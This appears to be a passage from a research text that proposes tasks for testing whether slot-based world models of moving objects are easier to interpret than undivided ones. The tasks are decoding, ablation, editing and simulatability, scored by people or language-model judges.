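Ross and colleagues tested what people could do with separated and mixed models, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested what a language model could explain about sparse and dense ones. Neither study used scenes with several moving objects, where the case for modelling things separately is clearest. The previous section's comparisons of slot models with entangled ones measured accuracy and planning, not whether anyone understood the models better.

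A direct test would train a slot model and an undivided model on the same film until they predicted it equally well. People or an automated interpreter would then get the internals of one model and do three tasks. First, they would use only the internals to work out A's position in unseen scenes. Second, they would name the parts that predict A, and the researchers would remove those parts to check whether only the forecasts for A got worse. Third, they would edit the internals so that the model predicted A sticking more often, and they would lose points for every change in the forecasts for B.

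A fourth task would be to predict what the model will do in a new scene. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls this simulatability, meaning how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given explanations of it. People already know how balls roll, so they can predict a good model of rolling balls without looking inside it. The test therefore has to include scenes that the model gets wrong. For example, a model might have learned from the oiled lanes to move A according to B's position. Someone who understands that model should be able to tell when it will fail.

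Using language models as judges makes the test cheaper but adds a similar problem, because they can often predict the outputs without using the explanation. Each judge would therefore have to predict the same outputs with and without the explanation, and the difference in scores would measure how much the explanation helped.
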